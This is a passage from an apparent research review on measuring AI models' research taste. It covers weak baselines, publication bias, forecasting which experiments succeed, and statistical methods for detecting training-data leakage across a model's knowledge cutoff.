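A published success can also be smaller than it looks, often because the method was compared with a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim judged that this was true of 60 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver. Some papers compared a fast, rough solution with a slow, accurate one, although the standard solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the baseline outperformed the published method in seven. One method's reported speedup fell from 1,000 times to 7, and another method went from 12 times faster than the baseline to at least 35 times slower.

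Better tuning of the baseline can have a similar effect. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting a language model's weights during training, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had claimed that various alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. When every algorithm was carefully tuned, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for the largest models in the study the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW setup made training up to twice as fast.

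SMOTE's gains depend on the measure. Intharah and colleagues tested it on 106 datasets, using six learning algorithms on each. Training with SMOTE beat training without it in 83.5 percent of cases on a measure that rewards the classifier for predicting the rare class more often, but in only 49.7 percent on a measure of how well the classifier separates the two classes.

Results in other areas are mixed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) re-tested methods for making language models more accurate and found that most followed the published trend, although none fully reproduced its published results. *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025) examined the comparisons in 21 papers on emotion recognition and found that 13 left out at least three published models that performed better than their own.

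Ellington and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write reasonable baseline models for their 36 tasks, using limited computing power and no pretrained weights. On 12 tasks, the typical attempt matched or beat the published deep learning method. The median baseline covered 95.5 percent of the distance between the score of a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, and the published score. Claude had access to the published score for most tasks, and some of its baselines were neural networks, so not all of them were simple. Still, the published methods evidently weren't needed to reach many of these scores.

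This is a problem for rediscovery tasks. Suppose a test asks an agent to match a paper's claimed twofold speed-up over a poorly tuned AdamW. The agent could reach the target by changing the learning rate, without finding the withheld method. If the test scores written conclusions instead, an agent that tunes AdamW properly and reports a 10 percent gain would score lower than one that remembers the published claim. Selecting papers that report success therefore rewards knowledge of the outcome, even when the reported outcome is exaggerated.

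### Using failed ideas

Test makers could include failed ideas from workshops on negative results, such as one on computer vision in 2017. *Position* (2024), which argues for embracing negative results in machine learning, mentions another, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", held at a leading conference. These collections are selective too. A workshop on unexpected failures gathers ideas that sounded good, so a model could learn that ideas in this part of the test are more likely to be wrong the more plausible they sound.

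Failures also take more work to establish than successes, since one working program is enough to show that a method can succeed. According to *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026), a convincing negative result has to rule out implementation errors, poor optimization, an unfair baseline and too little effort. For example, in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a study of a deepfake detector, the full design at first appeared to do worse than it should, but the shortfall disappeared when the researchers changed the training settings.

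With the search model's error rates, an idea with an even chance of working still has an 18 percent chance after one negative result and less than 5 percent after a second. Each failed target therefore needs at least two careful attempts, and different people should make them because one person could repeat the same bug.

Lee proposes sorting failures into flawed attempts, sound experiments that found no effect, and cases where nobody can tell which. Only the sound experiments are suitable as test targets, and identifying them takes an expert's time.

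### Choosing targets before the results are in

Test makers can avoid selecting on the outcome by choosing their targets before anyone knows the outcome. Registered reports would make this possible, since reviewers judge only the question and the methods. McGreivy and Hakim recommend registered reports for machine learning, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) argues that feedback before an experiment would be especially useful in a field with rising computing costs. Registered reports would also meet one of the main recommendations from Paleka and colleagues, to use only questions for which the test maker could verify every possible answer.

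The main drawback is delay, because the test maker has to wait for the experiments. There may also be few registered protocols to choose from. Only one of the 69 method papers in the SMOTE review had registered its protocol in advance, and it was the only one to report no advantage over simple baselines. A single case can't show that registration caused this result. Researchers also tend to register ideas they believe in, so the success rate for registered ideas would probably still be higher than for all the ideas researchers have.

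A laboratory's internal logs come closer to the full 100 ideas, since they include runs that nobody wrote up. Most laboratories have commercial reasons to keep them private, and outsiders can't check a test built on records they can't see. The logs can also be hard to interpret. An entry may record that a run stopped after two hours but not whether the idea failed, the code had a bug or somebody else needed the machine. A developer that tests its own model this way would have to make sure that its training data contained neither the logs nor the resulting code. Running every proposed experiment gives a complete record without a laboratory's help, but the test maker has to pay for all 100 experiments, 90 of which fail.

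### Tasks with no solution

The correct answer to some tasks could be "no method helps." If half of the tasks are like this and the agent knows it, the agent has to consider giving up, as the original researchers had to. After 16 of the 32 candidates have failed, the next one has a 2.1 percent chance of working, compared with 6.25 percent when a solution certainly exists.

An agent that always reports that nothing helps would be right on half of these tasks, so the test maker has to score the solvable and unsolvable ones separately. Matching a real success rate of 10 percent would take nine unsolvable tasks for every solvable one. An even mix needs fewer unsolvable tasks, and the test maker can use the two scores to calculate how the agent would do at other success rates, as in the table of 100 ideas. That calculation is accurate only if the failures in the test resemble ordinary failures.

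It is also very hard to know that a task has no solution. In early 2014, somebody might have concluded from many failed attempts that no simple change would make networks like Inception train ten times faster. A test based on that conclusion would have marked an agent wrong for finding one. The test maker can limit the question to a fixed list of candidates and test them all, but because results are noisy, each candidate needs several runs. Five runs for each of 32 candidates would take 160 GPU-hours per task, and the answer would cover only the methods on the list.

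## Research taste as compressed knowledge of what worked

*Research taste* is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at judging what results show. Researchers with good taste also know a great deal about what has worked before, and their taste may be largely that knowledge, condensed into a form that applies to new cases. If so, removing everything a model has learned about past outcomes, which test makers usually treat as a nuisance when measuring taste, would also remove much of the ability they want to measure.

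The argument for this view is that researchers think of more experiments than they can run, so much of research taste is guessing which ones will work. Guessing well requires a good prior, which researchers learn from past outcomes by reading papers and watching experiments succeed or fail. A language model has read about far more outcomes than any person, so it should have learned a similar prior. Wen and colleagues start from roughly this reasoning and suggest that models can acquire research intuition more efficiently than people because they can read so many papers.

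Any of these steps could be wrong. Taste may involve more than a prior about success, and people may get part of their prior from theory. A model may be trained on reports of many outcomes and still be unable to apply them to a new idea. Because of publication bias, most of those reports describe successes.

### A list of outcomes and a rule

Suppose a model has read the results of 1,000 experiments. It could store them as a list of separate facts, such as that batch normalization sped up the training of Inception. It could also store a rule, such as "keeping activations on a common scale allows higher learning rates, provided that each mini-batch has enough examples to estimate the mean and variance." The rule predicts the Inception result too, but unlike the list, it also makes predictions for networks nobody has tried, and it correctly predicts trouble when training uses one example at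 a time.

A rule can also take less space than the list it replaces. If a share $q$ of ideas work, recording which ones did takes at least

$$H(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits per idea on average, or 0.47 bits when $q$ is 10 percent. Suppose a rule approves 80 percent of the ideas that work and rejects 80 percent of those that don't. Someone who has the rule needs only 0.36 bits per idea to record where it was wrong. If the rule itself takes 1,000 bits to write down, it saves space once the list is longer than about 9,500 ideas. A model that has to fit many thousands of results into its weights can therefore do so more economically by learning rules. It will probably still memorize famous results and exceptions one by one, so a real model is likely to contain both.

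For a published result, the list and the rule give the same answer, so a rediscovery score can't show which one the model used. Telling them apart requires testing the model on outcomes that weren't in its training data. The most informative cases are those where the most similar past experiment suggests the wrong answer, because a model using only the list would have to rely on that experiment.

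Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They ran 2,653 experiments, each a change to a recipe for training or running a language model, and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much a change would help. In one part of the study, it predicted the effects of 71 changes to one of five training setups, either with no records of past experiments or with 244 records from the other four setups. None of the records covered the change being predicted or a near copy of it. A nearest-neighbor program received the same records. It predicts from the results of the most similar past experiments, which makes it about as close to a pure list as a forecaster can get.

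The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. The last column shows the improvement a researcher would miss by testing only the forecaster's top three of the 16 changes. Its unit is thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well a language model predicts text.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation, average of five setups | Rank correlation, Nanochat | Improvement lost, Nanochat |
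|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | | | 8.3 |
| Nearest neighbor, with records | 0.36 | −0.17 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, no records | 0.63 | 0.57 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, with records | 0.73 | 0.71 | 2.2 |

On Nanochat, following the most similar past results was worse than choosing at random. One of the changes was a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other setups, so the nearest-neighbor program predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

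Methods that worked in the past can therefore mislead when conditions change, and a forecaster that takes the conditions into account can avoid some of these mistakes. But Claude's success without records doesn't show that it reasoned from principles, because nanochat is a public project and Claude may have read what other people had tried on it.

The same study gives the best evidence that a good prior comes from outcomes, not just from thinking harder. The researchers compared 13 language models on one setup, with and without records from it. The weakest model with records (0.64) ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest model without them (0.62). Raising Claude's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

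### Learning from published comparisons

The main evidence that a model can learn such a prior from the literature comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from 51.9 to 77.0 percent. Both ideas in each pair came from the same paper, since differences in settings or data preparation may affect results across papers.

The starting figure makes the untrained model look worse than it was. The researchers asked every question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. A model that guesses afresh each time is right in both orders only 25 percent of the time, so 51.9 percent is well above guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better. If a share $s$ of the answers are right in both orders and a share $i$ change with the order, the ordinary accuracy is

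$$s+\frac{i}{2}.$$

For untrained GPT-4.1, this could range from 51.9 percent, if no answers changed, to about 76 percent, if every answer that got no credit had changed. For the trained model, the range is 77.0 to 88.5 percent. Training could have taught the model a lot about research or mainly taught it to give the same answer twice, but the truth is probably somewhere in between.

Training on the 6,000 pairs raised the older GPT-3.5's score much less, from 45.0 to 53.7 percent. The pairs may therefore have taught GPT-4.1 to use knowledge it already had, since GPT-3.5 should have gained more if they had contained everything a model needed. GPT-3.5's pretraining data ends in September 2021, so it included nothing about the recent methods that many of the pairs compare. But GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model, and Wen and colleagues suspect that both differences matter.

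Training GPT-4.1 on its own written explanations, chosen from those that had led to right answers, didn't help, and accuracy was about 48 percent. Training on outcomes alone worked much better, so the explanations didn't capture what the model learned from the outcomes.

The researchers also checked for shortcuts. The model was not just picking the newer idea, because its accuracy was similar whether the newer idea won, the older one won, or the two were published within three months of each other. The researchers then had a language model suggest 289 other features the system might favor, such as complexity. Accuracy averaged 81.3 percent where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5 percent where it pointed to the loser. The model relies on some of these features, but it does considerably more than follow any one of them. Relying on them isn't necessarily a mistake, because a feature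 that really does correlate with success belongs in a good prior.

### Experts and unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs in natural language processing, with five people assigned to each pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent for the trained model combined with a program that searches for older papers, a difference of seven pairs. If the two scores are treated as independent, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −5 to +36 points, so the evidence that the system beats experts is suggestive at best. However, the scoring favored the humans, who saw each pair in only one order.

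The experts' poor performance casts doubt on the idea that taste is mainly a good prior over outcomes. Most of them had published on the topic they judged, yet they did no better than chance. They didn't share a prior either. An individual's answer matched the group's majority 75.1 percent of the time, compared with the 69 percent expected if five people flipped coins. In *SciPredict*, a test of 405 predictions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, human experts were right only about 20 percent of the time and models between 14 and 26 percent.

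Perhaps these experts had little taste, or nine minutes with a summary wasn't enough time to use it. Good researchers may also depend less on predicting which idea will win than on noticing early that one is failing. A test that lets forecasters run experiments, as TasteVal does, would give them credit for noticing.

The last test used unpublished ideas. In an earlier study, researchers and an AI system had proposed new ways of prompting language models, and experts had spent an average of 103 hours testing each one. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, which left 33 pairs after they removed ties. Their system picked the winner in 21 of them, or 63.6 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from about 47 to 78 percent, so the result is consistent with anything from guessing to the 77 percent on published pairs. Because each pair compares a new idea with an established one,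 always picking the baseline would be right whenever the new idea failed, and in ordinary research that can easily be more than 63.6 percent of the time.

### How far the rule carries

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. No idea appeared in both training and test pairs, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering from its training pairs that a particular method tends to win. But the two sets covered the same years and many of the same leaderboards, so the model could still learn which family of methods does well on a given leaderboard.

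The researchers then tried two harder tests. One used 705 pairs from leaderboards in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, with results published from 2024 on. The other used the pairs Wen and colleagues collected. For all scores, a pair counts as correct only if the answer is right in both orders, so guessing gives about 25 percent.

| Model | Language leaderboards | Other fields, 2024 on | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
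|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, reasoning first | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% | |

The model that answers directly lost 31 points outside its own field. GPT-5, which was trained on neither set, lost 15, so roughly half of the drop probably comes from harder questions. The new pairs included near ties, which the original set left out. The other half suggests that much of what the small model had learned applied only to language tasks. It still did far better than before training, so some of what it learned carried over.

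The skill that carried over to the outside tests may not involve much insight. The version that did best on both tests often justified its choice by saying that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Nearly all the trained versions also favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs, which the researchers attribute to newer ideas often being stronger. The rule that newer methods win holds in every field with a leaderboard. It would help a model predict results it had never seen, but it would be useless for choosing among ideas that are all equally new.

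GPT-5 scored 61.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.7 percent on the same pairs. Gemini's score is well above 25 percent, though it looks like failure next to 50. Even without special training, commercial models evidently have some prior about which methods win. That weakens the argument that Gemini's low score rules out leakage.

### New ideas on familiar tasks

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, avoided published ideas. Three models instead proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight MLE-bench tasks. The researchers asked the models for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Five models then predicted the new score from the current code, the idea and the edit.

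Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82 percent of the ideas, while always answering "worse" would have been right for at most about 57 percent. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the results, compared with 13 percent for Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models. The researchers estimate that running only Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would capture, on average, about 70 percent of the gain from running the best idea.

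Nobody had published these outcomes, so no model could have memorized them. However, participants in the original competitions publicly discussed their methods for the same tasks. One task is to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed. A proposed change gave the program a column with the username of the person who gave the pizza, if known. The score improved by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96. The column largely gives away the answer, because an unsuccessful request has no giver. Opus 5.5 could have inferred this from the column's name or learned it from a discussion of the competition.

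Even a good prior can be wrong, so it doesn't replace running the experiment. On another task, identifying dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger when training the initial classifier, and expected this to lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. Each change was tested only once, so some of the surprises may be noise.

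### Agreement with researchers

Many research choices, such as those in work on the risks of future AI systems, have no outcome that anyone can check soon. The usual substitute for such work is to test whether a model agrees with experienced researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built such a test at Anthropic. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers per proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

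When the researchers first compared proposals, they agreed on which was better only 53 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore keeps only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal in 77 percent of these pairs. Claude Fable 5 picked that researcher's preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and the other models were close to the 50 percent expected by chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

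Fable 5's shortfall may be partly due to how it interpreted the task. Every proposal answered a motivating question, but the judges were instructed not to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on roughly a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

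Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement, which gives some idea of what taste consists of. In 23 percent of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In another 9 percent, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. These are disagreements about a prior, and more knowledge of outcomes could settle many of them. But in 21 percent of cases, the researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and knowing what had worked before wouldn't settle which weighting was right.

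Other tests use citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and trains models on citation data. The trained judge also worked on papers from later years and from fields outside its training data. In an earlier experiment, three leading models of 2025 without such training tried to predict which of 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models would gain citations faster. None could do this well from a description of the core idea, even though the papers came out long before the models did and the models had probably read some of the work that cites them.

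*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with the papers that people published in 2026. Human papers don't resemble one another very closely either, so the study used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26 percent of that level for the literature they cited and 18 percent for their ideas. They matched people far more often on the problem and the reason for studying it than on the method.

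Four of the six models were released in 2026 and could have been trained on some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate. They still matched fewer ideas than the two older models, reaching 14 percent of the human level compared with 26 percent. Zhong and colleagues also split the papers at the March 2026 cutoff of one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Relative to the human level, it did better on the papers it might have been trained on in 9 of 16 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Exposure seems to have made little difference here, though papers from the last months before a cutoff often have little effect on a model.

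### Agreeing and being right

A model can agree with experts and still be wrong about outcomes. On the 45 pairs that Wen and colleagues gave to experts, a model that perfectly predicted the majority vote would score 100 percent for agreement and 48.9 percent for accuracy. Their system was right on seven more pairs than the experts were, so it must have disagreed with them on at least seven, and a test of agreement would have counted every disagreement as an error.

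Citations have a similar problem. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses citations and conference awards to score predictions, but calls them imperfect proxies because visibility and the dynamics of a research community also affect them. A method may be cited often because it is easy to use or comes with good code. The thousands of papers that cite batch normalization show that the method was useful, but they also spread an explanation of it that was probably wrong.

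*IdeaTaste* shows the gap even more clearly. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but its proposals received the lowest scores when reviewers rated a sample without knowing who had written them. One reason may be that vague or conventional proposals are easier to match.

The reviewers also rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed than the human papers, at an average of 50 versus 71 on a scale from 0 to 100. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. But the reviewers read each paper's abstract, and published abstracts often report that the method worked, which a proposal can't do. Nobody ran the proposals, so the comparison can't show how many would have succeeded.

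Agreement is still worth measuring where no better measure exists, since a model that predicts a researcher's preferences can save that researcher time. But measuring it also allows a different kind of leakage, because a model trained on a community's papers, reviews and discussions can match its members' preferences without being able to predict what works. When Baig and colleagues added examples of preferences to the prompt, models often just checked which techniques a particular researcher favored.

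### What a prior about success leaves out

People also get their taste from past results, so a model's dependence on them doesn't mean it lacks taste. Someone who went from normalizing a network's inputs to normalizing its activations made good use of an old result, and a model that makes a similar inference on a new problem deserves the same credit. On the Inception task, however, the model already has the result it is supposed to infer. The knowledge may be stored in the same way in both cases, and only a problem whose outcome the model wasn't trained on can show whether that knowledge applies to new problems.

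Researchers mean more by taste than the ability to predict which changes will help. An experiment can also be worth running because its result is uncertain. A yes-or-no result provides one bit of information if both outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.29 bits on average if success is 95 percent likely. Someone who always runs the experiment most likely to succeed will make many small gains but learn little. Wang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open how a research agent should balance immediate improvement against gaining knowledge for later decisions.

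For example, Santurkar and colleagues added noise to a normalized network. Nobody would have expected the noise to improve the network, so a forecaster ranking changes by expected gain would have put this one near the bottom. The experiment was worth running because two explanations of batch normalization predicted different results. Designing it required expectations about what would happen under each explanation, and those came partly from past experiments, but a record of which techniques had worked wouldn't have led anyone to add noise.

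Interpreting strange results also depends partly on a prior. Knowing how such models usually perform would have been enough to make the FIRE-Bench agent doubt GPT-4o's low starting score in the self-correction task. But to find the cause, the agent would have had to think of possible faults and a way to check each one.

Choosing a problem is even harder to reduce to a forecast. A researcher can use a prior to estimate the chance that a project succeeds, but also has to decide what success would be worth. In 2014, a researcher might have thought that faster training and a small gain in accuracy were equally achievable. Faster training turned out to matter far more, because it let other people train networks that had been impractical before. Past outcomes offer some guidance, since earlier improvements in speed had also opened up new work. But there are far fewer such examples than there are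 leaderboard comparisons between methods, and it can take years to find out whether the choice was right.

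## Comparing problems from before and after the training cutoff

Several of the tests described above compared a model's scores on papers from before and after its training cutoff, because the model can't have learned the later results in training. If the two sets of papers are equally hard, higher scores on the earlier ones suggest leakage. This comparison doesn't require access to the training data. It also doesn't depend on finding copied text, so in principle it can detect outcome knowledge.

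### Two models on the same problems

Suppose an agent averages 60 points on papers from the year before its cutoff and 45 on papers from the year after. The 15-point drop could come from leakage, or the later papers could be harder. An older model whose cutoff precedes both sets of papers helps to separate the two. If it scores 40 on the earlier papers and 32 on the later ones, its 8-point drop estimates how much harder the later papers are, because it can't have seen either set. That leaves 7 points for leakage, and subtracting them from 60 gives the newer model an adjusted score of 53 on the earlier papers.

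Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It compares only the changes in score, so the older model doesn't have to be as good as the newer one. But a rise in difficulty has to affect both models equally. If the older model is so weak that it scores 3 on the earlier problems and 2 on the later ones, it has almost no room to drop, and 14 points of the newer model's 15-point drop will look like leakage.

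Sorting models by whether they could have seen a benchmark doesn't work well, because newer models are also more capable. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, and 9 of the benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a reference. When they used 69 models, the few unexposed ones were old and weak, and the estimated effect on one set of math problems changed sign depending on how they averaged over questions. They got a stable, positive effect only with a benchmark from the middle of the period, where exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability.

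### What else differs between earlier and later problems

Official cutoffs are vague, and *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, the developer of the Olmo models, gives another reason why. Developers remove near-duplicate documents before training, which makes it hard to tell which version of a document survived. A model's effective cutoff can therefore differ from topic to topic. If exposure raises scores by 10 points but 30 percent of the earlier papers left no trace in the model, the comparison will show a difference of only 7 points.

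Ideas that circulate before publication also shrink the difference, because the model may already know some of the supposedly new results. *Paper2Code* (2025) tests whether models can write the code for a machine learning paper. It uses papers from three 2024 conferences and models with an October 2023 cutoff, but says it can't rule out indirect exposure. Conference papers often go online months before the conference, so the date a paper first appeared anywhere is a safer guide than the conference date.

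Later problems can also resemble earlier ones. A model trained on papers about batch normalization has an advantage on a 2026 paper that normalizes some other quantity. This knowledge raises scores on both sides of the cutoff, so it cancels out, and the comparison measures only what the model gained from seeing the target papers' own results. *ResearchBench* (2025), a test of finding and ranking scientific hypotheses, reported nearly the same scores when it used only papers published after July 2024. That is some evidence against leakage from the target papers, but not against help from similar earlier papers.

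Problems from after the cutoff can be harder or easier than those from before it. Zhong and colleagues found that their model's citations matched the later papers better in all 16 comparisons, but the human papers shifted the same way.

The form of the question also affects the result. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from math and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The researchers then blanked out terms in 400 of the papers' abstracts and asked three of the models to fill them in. These models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on abstracts from after their cutoffs. On an older collection of math papers, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

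The models had probably learned something from the earlier papers, but it didn't help with the multi-step questions. Rediscovery tasks also restate a paper's problem in new words, so similar scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a model never saw the papers. The model may have failed to connect the papers with the task, and a stronger model might make the connection.

### How many tasks the comparison needs

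Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a model evaluation. For two separate groups of tasks, the number needed in each group is

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores between tasks and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The two $z$ values are 1.96 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80 percent *power*, the chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

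The best agent that Wang and colleagues tested on FIRE-Bench had a standard deviation of about 23 points. Detecting a 10-point difference takes $2\times 2.8^2\times 23^2/10^2$, or about 83 tasks on each side of the cutoff. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 332. With eight tasks on each side, the most in any group of FIRE-Bench's cutoff comparison, we could detect only a difference of about 32 points or more.

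Adding a control model doesn't necessarily increase the number of tasks needed. If two models' scores on the same task have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.5, this equals $\sigma^2$, so difference-in-differences needs about 83 tasks on each side of the cutoff, the same as without a control. It needs about 42 with a correlation of 0.75 and 166 with no correlation.

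Running each task several times reduces the noise between runs but not the differences between tasks. Related tasks also provide less information than independent ones. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. Test makers therefore need about 83 separate papers on each side of the cutoff, not 83 questions from a few papers.

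When a model is new, few papers have been published since its training cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, had only three questions from after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The model scored 18.5 points higher on those three than on the earlier questions, but a difference based on three questions is very weak evidence.

A larger sample doesn't remove the confounds. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's hit rate was 1.6 points higher for periods its training data might have covered, with a 95 percent interval from −5.3 to +8.5. That interval accounts only for chance variation, but the two groups of periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty, so leakage could be larger than the interval suggests.

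### Measuring leakage in forecasts of world events

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* examines when the comparison can measure leakage. A model's score on a question is the crowd's squared error minus the model's. If an event happens after the crowd gave it a probability of 0.4 and the model gave it 0.5, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.25, so the model scores 0.11.

The researchers first showed that models can fail the simple comparison without leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061. Models know most about the world just before their cutoff, which gives them a legitimate advantage on questions settled soon afterwards. The researchers call this *recency*.

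It also proves that no number of scored questions can separate recency from leakage without outside information. Suppose a model's average squared error before the cutoff is 0.15. Without leakage, the error could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could have lowered it by anything from 0 to 0.85.

A control model can supply the missing information, and so can the way the score changes around the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while leakage stops at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in the score at that date is a sign of leakage.

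To test these methods, the researchers trained two copies of an open model on about 95 million tokens of text. The text was the same for both copies, except that news-style documents about forecasting questions stated the outcomes in only one version. The estimated leakage was close to zero for questions with no such documents, about 0.01 for questions with one, and 0.063 for questions with 64.

The average score of the copy that saw the outcomes dropped by 0.052 at the cutoff, compared with 0.012 for the other copy. But its actual gain per question averaged only 0.024. Because 83 percent of the stated outcomes were "no", this copy had learned to lean toward "no", which lowered its scores on later questions and made the drop larger. Machine learning papers mostly report successes, so a model trained on them could learn to lean toward "yes".

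On real models, the results were mixed:

- Five models had positive gaps in the simple comparison, but none had a significantly positive gap after adjustment with GPT-5 as the control. These tests could have missed effects smaller than 0.046 to 0.098. Using the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control raised one estimate to 0.055.
- GPT-5.5 dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95 percent interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The comparison was with forecasts that related models had made in real time. Compared with other companies' models, the drop was 0.034 and not significant.
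- On dated coding problems, where earlier work had documented contamination, GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 points at its own cutoff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5. Neither dropped significantly at any other date tested.

Adjusting a score means subtracting the estimated leakage from it, as in the example with the two agents. This requires a leakage estimate that covers all the questions from before the cutoff. A sudden drop in scores measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it can't correct a whole score by itself.

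Leakage can also change which model looks best. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events from before their cutoffs, though the comparison didn't adjust for recency or difficulty. Claude Opus fell from second place to ninth when only the 94 questions without leakage counted. Xiao and Cheng found that rewording the questions hardly changed the ranking of 47 publicly released models, but rewording doesn't remove the advantage of knowing the outcomes.

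### Forecasting across the sciences

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the comparison to scientific research. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 from artificial intelligence. For the natural sciences, they dated each advance by its earliest record in several databases, which reduces the problem of early circulation. They asked models whether an advance would happen by a certain date, which of several technical approaches would achieve it, how the model would solve the problem, and when the result would appear.

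The table shows accuracy on problems from after each model's cutoff, with the change from before the cutoff in parentheses. Guessing gives 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions and 25 percent on the choice of approach.

| Model | Cutoff | Will it happen? | Which approach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 49.1% (−1.2) | 79.2% (−3.8) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 52.6% (+3.1) | 69.9% (−6.3) |
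| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 48.0% (−0.8) | 58.9% (−3.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 52.6% (+5.0) | 46.6% (−3.1) |

Of the four tasks, choosing the approach that worked comes closest to using outcome knowledge, and all four models scored 3 to 6 points lower on it for problems from after their cutoffs. This could be a small leakage effect, but recency or harder questions could also explain it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whose cutoffs precede every advance in the set, could serve as controls. If their scores drop by as much at the four models' cutoff dates, the later questions are probably harder.

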